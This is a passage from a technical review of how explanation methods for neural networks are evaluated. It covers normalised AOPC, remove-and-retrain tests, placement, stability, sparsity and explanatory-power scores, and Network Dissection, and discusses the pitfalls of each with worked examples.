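*f*₂ scores better than *f*₁ on both comprehensiveness (0.90 to 0.75) and sufficiency (0.35 to 0.50, where lower is better), though neither explanation contains any error. *f*₂ relies heavily on one feature, while *f*₁ spreads its decision over several. A person might well prefer a model that uses few features, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure that preference separately.

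A wrong explanation of one model can outscore a correct explanation of the other. Suppose a faulty method swaps the top two features of *f*₂. The falls become 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and their average of 0.775 is above the 0.75 that a correct explanation of *f*₁ receives.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order could produce for that model and that input, and rescaling:

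normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

For these two models, the limits are the scores in the last row of the table. The normalised comprehensiveness of *f*₁ is (0.75 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50) = 1, and that of *f*₂ is (0.90 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) = 1. Both normalised sufficiency scores are 0, the best possible. The faulty explanation of *f*₂ now gets (0.775 − 0.35)/0.55, or about 0.77, and scores below both correct ones. A random order averages 0.625 for either model, which becomes 0.5 after normalisation.

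The limits move further when features work in combination. A model might add 0.7 to a loan applicant's score if they have a steady job or a guarantor, and 0.3 if they own a home or have savings. For an applicant with all four, removing the job changes nothing while the guarantor remains. With the best order of removal, the score has fallen by 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 after each step, an average of 0.6. A second model requires both the job and the guarantor for its 0.7, and both the home and the savings for its 0.3. Removing the job alone lowers this model's score by 0.7, and the best order averages 0.925. Edin and colleagues found that AOPC can only lie between 0.325 and 0.6 for the "or" model and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the "and" model. The worst possible ranking of features for the "and" model therefore gets a higher comprehensiveness than the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

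### Finding the limits

Four features can be removed in 24 different orders, and a computer can try them all. Twelve features can be removed in 479,001,600 orders, but these involve only 4,096 different partly blanked inputs, so a program that stores the outputs can save a great deal of work. For a review of a hundred words, trying everything is infeasible.

Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds the order one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. The number kept is the beam width. Suppose a model adds 0.7 for a job, a guarantor or both, and 0.3 for a home. A search of width 1 removes the home first, because that lowers the output most, and ends with total falls of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, an average of 0.53. The order job, guarantor, home is better, with total falls of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 and an average of 0.57, but a search of width 1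 misses it because removing the job first has no effect. A search of width 2 also keeps the order that starts with the job, so it finds the better one.

Ordinary AOPC takes *N* runs of the model, while the normalised version takes about *BN*² for a beam of width *B*. For a hundred-word text at width 5, that is roughly 50,000 runs instead of 100. On one powerful graphics processor, this took about a minute for BERT, a transformer with 110 million weights, and texts of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) took around ten minutes each. Edin and colleagues widened the beam until the limits stopped changing. Width 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but the news articles in AG-News needed 1,000, even though they were short. They suspect that the networks trained on those articles respond to groups of words that have to be removed together, like the job and the guarantor, but haven't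 verified this.

### How normalising changed the rankings

The experiments covered twelve publicly available language models, each trained on one of five tasks, such as judging film reviews or sorting news. The models used four transformer designs: BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Edin and colleagues also used 339 Yelp reviews short enough to try every removal order. On these reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp and around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

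They then applied eight explanation methods to the models and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
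|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A coefficient of 0.25 means that about three in eight pairs of models swapped places. The rankings of explanation methods within a model changed much less. For a single input they can't change, because rescaling every method's score by the same two limits preserves their order. Changes appear only when scores are averaged over many inputs. The model rankings did not change for sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, which is an exception to the pattern. But SNLI and AG-News were each tested with only three models, so a single swap changes those figures a lot.

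Normalising mattered most for short texts. In a 100-word review where two words determine the whole decision, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a perfect explanation scores 0.996 on comprehensiveness and 0.014 on sufficiency, because the other 98 words have no effect and only dilute the average. In a four-word text with the same two decisive words, the scores are 0.90 and 0.35. Every model's limits are closer to 0 and 1 on long texts, so normalising has less to correct.

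Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, the explanation method that did best, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same ones. All eight methods did worse on that RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that it combines words in ways that break the methods' simplifying assumptions, for instance that each word acts independently. If so, the 0.44 depends on the method as well as the model, and a better method might raise it. The experiments used only one trained model for each combination of design and task, so they can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the seed. According to Edin and colleagues, researchers need to normalise even when they compare two seeds of the same architecture, since small differences in the weights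 shift the limits.

Edin and colleagues found eleven earlier studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC across models without normalising it. Some of these, including Chen and Ji, Li and colleagues, and Bhalla and colleagues, introduce training methods meant to make networks more interpretable. Sekhon and colleagues propose a network layer meant to be self-explaining. Others, such as Hase and colleagues and Nielsen and colleagues, examine explanation methods under different conditions. As the two linear models illustrate, if a training method leads a network to use fewer words, comprehensiveness goes up even if the explanations are no more accurate than before. Edin and colleagues did not recompute the eleven comparisons, so the studies' conclusions could still be right, but unnormalised scores are weak evidence for them.

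Other faithfulness measures probably have similar problems. One counts how many features must be removed before the decision flips, and it again gives the better score to a model that relies on few features. Another, sensitivity-*n*, requires the attributions of any *n* features to add up to the fall in output when all *n* are removed. No attributions can satisfy it for both *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 if the model outputs 1 when either of two features is present. With both present, removing one changes nothing, so each attribution must be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the attributions must add up to 1.

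### Inputs unlike anything in training

Normalising does not address another objection. Networks learn from whole photographs and sentences, so when a photograph has grey holes in it, the output may fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing part was important. Edin and colleagues met this problem with GPT-2, which has no placeholder for a missing word. They replaced words with the end-of-text marker instead, and they suspect that several of these markers in the middle of a sentence may disrupt the model whichever words they replace. BERT was trained with placeholders, so it does not have this problem, and that difference alone could make the two designs rank differently.

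Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The network was 76.68% accurate on intact images, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained from scratch on images with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but the original network could not use it in that form.

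A network's behaviour on such inputs is also easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to improve comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by detecting reduced texts and treating them differently from whole ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.05 to 0.59, while the F1 score, a measure of how well the system answers, stayed at 58.4. On a set of medical-trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65. Random explanations are not faithful, so a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness if whoever built the network had a reason to raise it.

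### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An explanation method first ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. The researcher replaces the top 10% in each image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The researcher then repeats this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. Because the new network is trained on altered images, they should not be unfamiliar to it during testing. If the explanation method found the important pixels, accuracy should drop sharply, or at least more than when the pixels are chosen at random.

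Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image collections. They made 540 altered datasets, half of them for a reversed test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks.

Three common methods did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal: plain gradients, guided backpropagation, and integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. They also did no better than an edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the network. Without retraining, the same three methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than chance. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image; SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

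Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the correct answer, and that information was weak. They fitted a linear model and then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the order were a good one. With retraining, accuracy fell only once they began removing the informative features. They take this as support for retraining.

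The example can be read the other way. In its formula, all 16 features also share a large random disturbance, which differs from case to case. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. Removing those 12 features hurts the original model because it used them, but a retrained model can learn to do without them. So the test without retraining was closer to measuring what the trained model relied on, while ROAR measured which features contain information about the answer. What the trained model relied on matters more to an applicant who wants to know why a particular network refused their loan.

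Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one they set out to explain, although it has the same architecture. If two features carry the same information, removing one may leave accuracy unchanged even though the original network depended on it. They expect accuracy to drop sharply once both are removed, which is one reason to test several levels of removal.

### Objections to retraining

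Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, tried to explain why methods with a sound mathematical basis did worse than chance. In their view, a method scores well on ROAR only if it finds every feature that could help with the task. A network may not use all of these features, and an accurate explanation will rank the unused ones near the bottom. They therefore stay in the input when the top-ranked features are removed, and the retrained network learns to use them.

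They emphasise negative attributions. An attribution is negative when a feature counts against the network's decision. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so the strongly negative ones are removed last, even though they are often informative. In a picture of a handwritten 7, the pixels that also fit a 1 may count against "7". Once the other pixels are removed, these form a recognisable 1, and the new network can learn that this 1 means 7.

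A feature can get a negative attribution for a class even if it raises that class's raw score. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes, "7" and "1", each with a raw score of 1 and therefore a probability of 50%. If a feature then adds 0.5 to the score for "7" and 2 to the score for "1", the scores become 1.5 and 3, and the probability of "7" drops to about 18%. The feature's attribution for the probability of "7" is negative because it raised the score for "1" more.

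Cai and colleagues' main remedy is to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest. A good explanation should then leave the new network with high accuracy. They also tried a cheaper version that starts from the original network and adjusts only its last layer, on a tenth of the training images and for far fewer rounds. It is about a hundred times faster, and it stays closer to the network that the explanation is about. With 90% of the pixels gone, a small network for handwritten digits reached these accuracies:

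| Pixels ranked by | Top 90% removed, full retraining (lower is better) | Top 10% kept, full retraining (higher is better) | Top 10% kept, last layer adjusted (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 78.6% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| Plain gradients | 88.9% | 94.4% | 59.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 74.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% |

Integrated gradients came last under ROAR and first in both of the other tests. After the top 90% of the pixels were removed, the remaining tenth was enough for 97% accuracy, which fits the account of negative attributions. On two sets of colour photographs, they again came first in both of the other tests, but under ROAR they came third of the four on one set and second on the other, just behind the random choice.

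There are two reasons for caution about the remedy. Cai and colleagues judge it partly by whether it ranks integrated gradients above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above plain gradients, as theory predicts. If the theory were wrong about real networks, the remedy would be wrong too. The shape of the kept pixels may also reveal the answer. Because these pixels are selected to explain the original network's decision, an image of a 7 may keep a 7-shaped pattern of pixels that a new network can recognise whatever their colours. Rong and colleagues raised this objection to ROAR in 2022 and designed a variant called ROAD to reduce the leak.

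Another flaw is that accuracy after retraining depends on the shape of the removed regions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. A retrained network was 71% accurate when they removed half of the pixels one by one, but only 28% accurate when they removed a single rectangle covering half the image. Neither choice of pixels depended on the network. Accuracy was higher with scattered removal because the neighbouring pixels that remained gave clues to the missing ones.

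An explanation method can score better simply by producing blurrier maps. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several methods and repeated ROAR on three image collections. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported the same effect. The method it proposed scored slightly below two others on ROAR, and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

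Song and colleagues also prove that a map can score better after losing all its information about the network. In their example, there are two features, each a coin flip, and the right answer always equals the first. An accurate map names whichever feature the network uses, which might be the useless second one. Removing the second feature leaves the answer available from the first, so the accurate map scores badly. A map that always names the first feature gets a perfect score because removing that feature removes the answer, even though the map is the same for every network. This may also be part of why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered parts of the image. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside any ROAR score. In a comparison of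 architectures, a network with coarser maps would have the same unearned advantage.

Cai and colleagues' larger experiment shows that the choice of explanation method can matter a lot when comparing architectures. They applied their last-layer test to two networks trained on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the Swin transformer, which processes an image through small windows. Integrated gradients clearly beat a random choice of pixels on ResNet-50, but performed almost the same as a random choice on the transformer.

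One suspected cause is that effects cancel along the path from the blank image to the real one. For the function (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², the output stays at 0 if both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, so both get an attribution of 0, even though changing either one alone would change the result. Adding random noise to the path removes the cancellation, and with noise, integrated gradients worked on the transformer again. A researcher who tried only the plain version would have concluded that the transformer's decisions were much harder to explain than the convolutional network's.

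## Are the explanations well placed, stable, short and informative?

Removal tests alter the input, and a network may react to the alteration in ways that have little to do with the explanation. Researchers have therefore also scored explanations directly, by checking whether an attribution map highlights the right part of the input, whether it stays the same when little has changed, how few features it uses, and how much information it carries. Each score assumes something about what a good explanation looks like, and a map can sometimes meet that assumption without reflecting the network at all.

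### Pointing at the object

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game. They chose a type of object that was present in a picture, such as a dog, generated the network's heat map for "dog", and found its hottest point. If that point lay on a dog that people had marked, or within 15 pixels of one, they counted a hit. The score for each type of object is

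accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the average over all types. The rest of the map has no effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, proposed an energy-based version that uses all of it:

energy score = (sum of the map's values inside the object's box) / (sum of all its values)

Suppose a picture consists of six equal squares and the dog fills two of them. Map A gives the dog's squares 3 and 0, and the others 2, 2, 2 and 1. Map B gives the dog's squares 3 and 3, and the others 4, 0, 0 and 0. In the pointing game, map A is a hit and map B is a miss, but map A's energy score is only 0.3 and map B's is 0.6. An even map would score 0.33, higher than map A. *The Weighting Game* (2022) warns that the pointing game can favour particular combinations of explanation method and model, because it ignores how the map is spread.

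Photographers tend to put objects in the middle, so a placement score means little without a baseline. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on one standard collection of photographs. Plain gradients scored between 76% and 79% on three convolutional networks, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on one of them, below the baseline. On a second collection with more crowded scenes, the centre scored only 27.7%. *READ* (2026) reports the same problem with video, where a control that always marks the centre got substantial scores although it ignored the video, the network and the class. Wang and colleagues left out images in which the object fills more than half the picture, because they are unsuitable for testing placement.

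Placement scores assume that a good model relies on the labelled object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show a failure in which the map for a sink highlights the tap, since sinks and taps usually appear together. The pointing game counts this as a miss. But if the network recognises sinks by their taps, the map is right, and a map centred on the sink would have hidden that. Networks that draw boxes around objects may similarly use what lies outside the box, as *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) points out.

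*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better placement brings better faithfulness. The study trained ResNet-50 to tell apart three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices, once normally and once with an extra objective that encourages the heat map to move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The extra objective raised the pointing-game score from 27% to 36%, and the share of the map inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. Among the removal tests, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57. The changes in these tests are about the same size as the variation between groups of patients, and the study used a single seed, so the fairest reading is that it found no clear gain in faithfulness.

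The tumour images also show why a low placement score can be hard to interpret. Both networks were over 94% accurate on pituitary tumours, but the hottest point fell on the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier research had found that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this collection from parts of the image outside the tumour. The maps may therefore be inaccurate, or they may accurately show that the network uses the wrong evidence. Someone who already knows the maps are faithful can use placement to judge the network. Colombo, Fiorenza and Mongardi's *A Flexible Metric-Based Approach to Assess Neural Network Interpretability in Image Classification* uses placement this way to rank five image architectures, on the grounds that people recognise objects largely by shape, but does not test whether its maps are faithful.

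### Small changes to the input

A loan applicant who requests $20,100 instead of $20,000 should normally get much the same explanation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure this with maximum sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation Φ when the input *x* moves by no more than a distance *r*:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖Φ(*f*, *y*) − Φ(*f*, *x*)‖, over all *y* within *r* of *x*

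Suppose the attributions for income, sum requested and past defaults are (0.1, 0.3, 0.2). A researcher makes three slightly altered copies of the application and gets (0.1, 0.3, 0.2), (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, −0.2). These differ from the original by 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the estimated maximum change is 0.5. The true maximum may be higher, because the three copies may not include the worst case.

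A constant map, which gives the same attributions for every input, has a maximum sensitivity of 0, the best possible score, but contains no information about any decision. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they also note that the network itself may be sensitive. If an extra $100 turns an approval into a refusal, a faithful explanation may have to change a lot.

They suggest reducing sensitivity only as far as faithfulness allows. They measure faithfulness by infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict for an altered input and the actual change. On handwritten digits, averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image cut maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. So some of the instability in plain gradients was noise, and removing it made the maps more faithful as well as more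 stable.

Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* tests whether the image changes that most affect a prediction also most affect its explanation, instead of requiring explanations to stay the same. The method hides random patches of an image thousands of times, recording how much the prediction changes and how similar the new explanation is to the original. It then ranks the patches by their effect on each and correlates the two rankings. This allows for a network whose predictions are sensitive to changes in the input, but hiding patches creates unfamiliar inputs, which also complicate removal tests.

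### Small changes to the training data

*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) changed the training data instead of the input. They split the data into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts. For every image, they compared the map from the network that had not trained on it with the maps from the four that had. The distance between two maps is one minus the absolute rank correlation of their pixels, so it is 0 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order.

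Fel and colleagues put the distances into two groups. S₌ contains the cases where both networks classified the image correctly, and S≠ the cases where only one did. They then calculate mean generalisability (MeGe) and relative consistency (ReCo):

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance in S₌)

ReCo = max over γ of [TPR(γ) + TNR(γ) − 1]

TPR(γ) is the share of distances at or below a threshold γ that belong to S₌, and TNR(γ) is the share of distances above γ that belong to S≠. MeGe is high if two networks that are both right give similar maps. ReCo is high if, in addition, the maps differ when one network is right and the other is wrong.

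For example, let S₌ contain the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and S≠ contain 0.4 and 0.8. The average distance in S₌ is 0.3, so MeGe is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The best threshold is 0.6. Four of the five distances up to 0.6 belong to S₌, and the only distance above it belongs to S≠, so ReCo is 4/5 + 1 − 1 = 0.8. A map that marks the same few pixels in every image makes all the distances 0. Its MeGe is the maximum of 1, but no threshold can separate the two groups, so it fails on ReCo.

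Both measures assume that networks should reach the same correct answer for the same reasons. The networks that Black and colleagues trained on German Credit often did not, so perfectly faithful maps of them would get a low MeGe. The score therefore describes the training procedure as well as the explanation method. This is useful for comparing architectures, because the result depends on five trained models instead of one.

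To check the scores, Fel and colleagues damaged their networks by adding noise to the weights or training on wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo both fell as the damage increased. A measure of faithfulness hardly changed, as expected, since a bad network can still have a faithful explanation. They also found a flaw in MeGe. Some methods, including integrated gradients, multiply the attributions by the input, which is the same for every network, so the maps look more alike than they should. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, integrated gradients scored higher than plain gradients on MeGe (0.58 to 0.45) but lower on ReCo (0.11 to 0.15).

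Fel and colleagues then compared two kinds of network on CIFAR-10. One was ResNet-18, a common convolutional design. The other was a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output cannot change faster than its input:

|*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)| ≤ |*x*₁ − *x*₂| for all inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ build a coarse heat map from one of the last convolutional layers. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the network's output.

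| Explanation method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradients times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The 1-Lipschitz network did better with six of the seven methods, and Fel and colleagues report the same pattern for MeGe. The improvement is largest for methods that use gradients at the input, which makes sense because the constraint limits those gradients. A researcher who used only Grad-CAM would have seen almost no difference between the networks, and one who used only Grad-CAM++ would have ranked them in the opposite order.

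The 1-Lipschitz network's advantage may come partly from its small size, since it had only three convolutional layers. Both kinds of network were about 78% accurate, whereas Tan trained a ResNet-18 to 93% on the same photographs, so the result may not hold for more accurate networks. Some of the published MeGe scores are also below 0.5, which the formula cannot produce if the distances lie between 0 and 1, so the ReCo scores are the safer evidence.

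### Short explanations

Edin and colleagues argued that researchers should measure a preference for models that use few features separately from faithfulness. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, do this with entropy. They divide the size of each attribution *a*ᵢ by the total to get its share *p*ᵢ, and then compute

*p*ᵢ = |*a*ᵢ| / Σ|*a*ⱼ|

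complexity = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The two linear models from the AOPC example have weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Their complexities are 1.28 and 0.80, so the second has the simpler explanation. With four attributions, complexity ranges from 0, when only one is non-zero, to ln 4, or 1.39, when all are equal.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all the attributions are equal and approaches 1 if a single feature has all the attribution. The same two models score 0.25 and 0.55, so here the Gini index agrees with the complexity measure. The two can disagree when networks take inputs of different sizes. Adding four blank pixels with no attribution to the second model leaves its complexity at 0.80 but raises its Gini index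 to 0.78. Splitting every pixel into four equal ones leaves the Gini index at 0.55 but raises the complexity to 2.19. A comparison between architectures that take images at different resolutions could therefore depend on which measure the researcher picked.

Both measures are based on the assumption that people can take in only so much at once. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still gives this reason for applying entropy to language models. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), entropy is convenient to compute but may not match what people find complex. For example, a hundred equally marked pixels have the same entropy whether they outline a dog's ear or are scattered across the picture. The paper also describes an alternative from Nguyen and Martínez, which is the smallest number of features that must stay in the input to keep the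 model's performance within a set tolerance. This number depends on the model's behaviour, so a map that marks only a few irrelevant features scores badly.

Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training, a form of robust training, gave sparser maps with little or no loss of accuracy in convolutional networks tested on images of digits and clothing. They also proved that in single-layer models it tends to shrink the weights of features only weakly related to the right answer, so the sparser maps reflect a real change in the model. Sun Jun's team, however, found no reliable gain in explainability from robust training. The two groups tested different networks, but the contrast suggests that a network can have sparse maps without following a simple rule.

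A map that marks only the central pixel of every image can be drawn without running the network, yet it would have a complexity of 0, a maximum sensitivity of 0 and a MeGe of 1. It would also score 69.5% in the pointing game on the photographs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues used. Brevity, stability and placement can therefore help to choose among faithful maps, but they can't replace a test of faithfulness.

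### Explanatory power

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, made an early attempt to compare two models by their explainability. They ruled out removal tests for this purpose because deleting a word affects different kinds of model differently. Instead, they asked how useful the explanations were for sorting documents by topic.

Two models were trained on 11,314 newsgroup posts on twenty topics and tested on 7,532 others, all with the headers removed. One was a convolutional network that reads two words at a time. It represents each word by a vector of 300 numbers, learned beforehand from other text so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. The other was a support vector machine that gives a weight to each of 70,631 words and ignores their order. The network was 80.19% accurate and the support vector machine 80.10%.

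Arras and colleagues calculated each model's explanatory power index in four steps:

1. Use layer-wise relevance propagation to score how much each word contributed to the topic the model chose.
2. Multiply each word's vector by its relevance and add up the results, which gives one summary vector for the post. For the support vector machine, the summary is simply the list of relevances, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary.
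3. Scale the summary vectors to the same length and split them at random into two halves. Classify each post in one half by a vote among its *K* nearest neighbours in the other half.
4. Average the accuracy over ten random splits and take the best result over different values of *K*.

In symbols, for a model *f*, relevances *R* and posts *x*⁽¹⁾ to *x*⁽ᴺ⁾,

*d*(*x*) = Σ *R*ₜ*x*ₜ, summed over the words *t* in the post

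EPI(*f*, *R*) = max over *K* of the nearest-neighbour accuracy on *d*(*x*⁽¹⁾), …, *d*(*x*⁽ᴺ⁾)

Suppose word vectors have two numbers, with "orbit" at (1, 0), "doctor" at (0, 1) and "the" at (0.5, 0.5), and a post about space contains all three words. If a model gives them relevances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0, in that order, the summary is (0.8, 0.1), close to the summaries of other posts about space. If it gives each word 0.3, the summary is (0.45, 0.45), halfway between space and medicine, and a vote among its nearest neighbours may give the wrong topic.

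For the network, Arras and colleagues also tried a finer version that scores each of the 300 numbers in a word's vector separately. They repeated the test with relevances from gradients, and again without a model, weighting each word only by how often it occurs and how rare it is elsewhere.

| Source of the weights | Network, each number scored | Network, each word scored | Support vector machine |
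|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.808 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Gradients | 0.799 | 0.777 | 0.784 |
| No model | – | 0.682 | 0.759 |

The evidence is thin for Arras and colleagues' conclusion that the network is more explainable. The best scores differ by about one percentage point, which is significant only at the 10% level. The network also scores below the support vector machine when each word gets a single relevance score, which is the version a reader would see as highlighted text. The ten splits vary only the test posts, so they don't show how much a new training run would change the scores.

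The index also depends on how the model represents words. The network could recognise "weightlessness" as a word about space, although it never appeared in the training posts, because the pretrained word vectors encoded that association. The support vector machine had to ignore the word. Part of the network's lead may therefore come from the word vectors rather than its layers.

The test involves no human participants. To support the claim that people would understand the network better, Arras and colleagues compared highlighted posts and lists of top words. The support vector machine gave high relevance to "the" and "is", and it linked "she" with medicine because the word occurred 18 times in one medical post. The network highlighted fewer words, mostly ones about the topic. These examples are convincing, but they show only that the explanations are plausible.

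The most important omission is faithfulness. The relevances explain the topic the model chose, so the summary vector can contain information about that choice. An explanation method could ignore the model's reasons and give relevance to a single position in the word vectors, a different one for each topic. All posts the model assigned to space would then get the same summary vector, and their neighbours would vote for space. The index would be close to the model's accuracy of 80%, about the same as the real explanations achieved.

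The index can also be high when a faithful explanation reveals a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Summary vectors built around that word would sort similar posts well, so the explanations would score as informative, even though they show that the classifier was not judging posts by their religious content.

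## Can people or language models describe what the network's parts do?

Scores for placement, stability, brevity and explanatory power apply to explanations of single decisions. Other researchers score a network by how many of its internal units people can describe, or by how good the descriptions are. If people can describe what each unit responds to, they may be able to work out how the network reaches its decisions in general.

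### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this for image networks. They gathered pictures in which people had marked the pixels belonging to particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They then tested each channel of a convolutional layer in four steps:

1. Run the network on all the pictures and record where in each picture the channel is active, and how strongly.
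2. Set a threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge the channel's activity map to the size of the picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either.

For a channel *k* and a concept *c*, with *M* for the marked pixels, *L* for the labelled ones and sums over all pictures *x*, the ratio is

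IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*_c(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*_c(*x*)|

This is the same ratio that gave "animal" 3 out of 6 for the neuron that responds to pets, but computed over pixels instead of images. A channel counts as a detector of a concept if its ratio for that concept is above 0.04, and the layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

Suppose a channel marks 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 30,000, and 6,000 pixels are in both areas. The ratio is 6,000/34,000, or 0.18, so the channel counts as a lamp detector. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, though. With an overlap of only 1,600 pixels, the ratio is 1,600/38,400, just over 0.04, and the channel still counts as a lamp detector even though 84% of the pixels it marks are not on lamps.

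Bau and colleagues also randomly rotated a layer's channels, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contains the same information and can support the same decisions, but far fewer of its units matched a concept. The score therefore depends on both what the layer has learned and which units a researcher examines. In their comparison of architectures, ResNet had the most detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

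The method can find only concepts that somebody has labelled, so it counts a channel that responds reliably to an unlabelled pattern as unreadable. The count also favours wide layers, since a layer with 2,000 channels has more chances to match a concept than one with 500.

### Asking people to predict a unit's activity

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a test that doesn't need a list of concepts. For each question, the participant sees nine reference images that activate one unit most strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant chooses which of two new photographs fits the strongly activating set, without having to name what the unit responds to.

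The reference images are photographs from ImageNet in one version of the test and synthetic images in the other. Feature visualisation produces the synthetic images: a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activity. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. If people guess whenever they see no pattern, a score of 80% means they saw the pattern about 60% of the time, because 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8.

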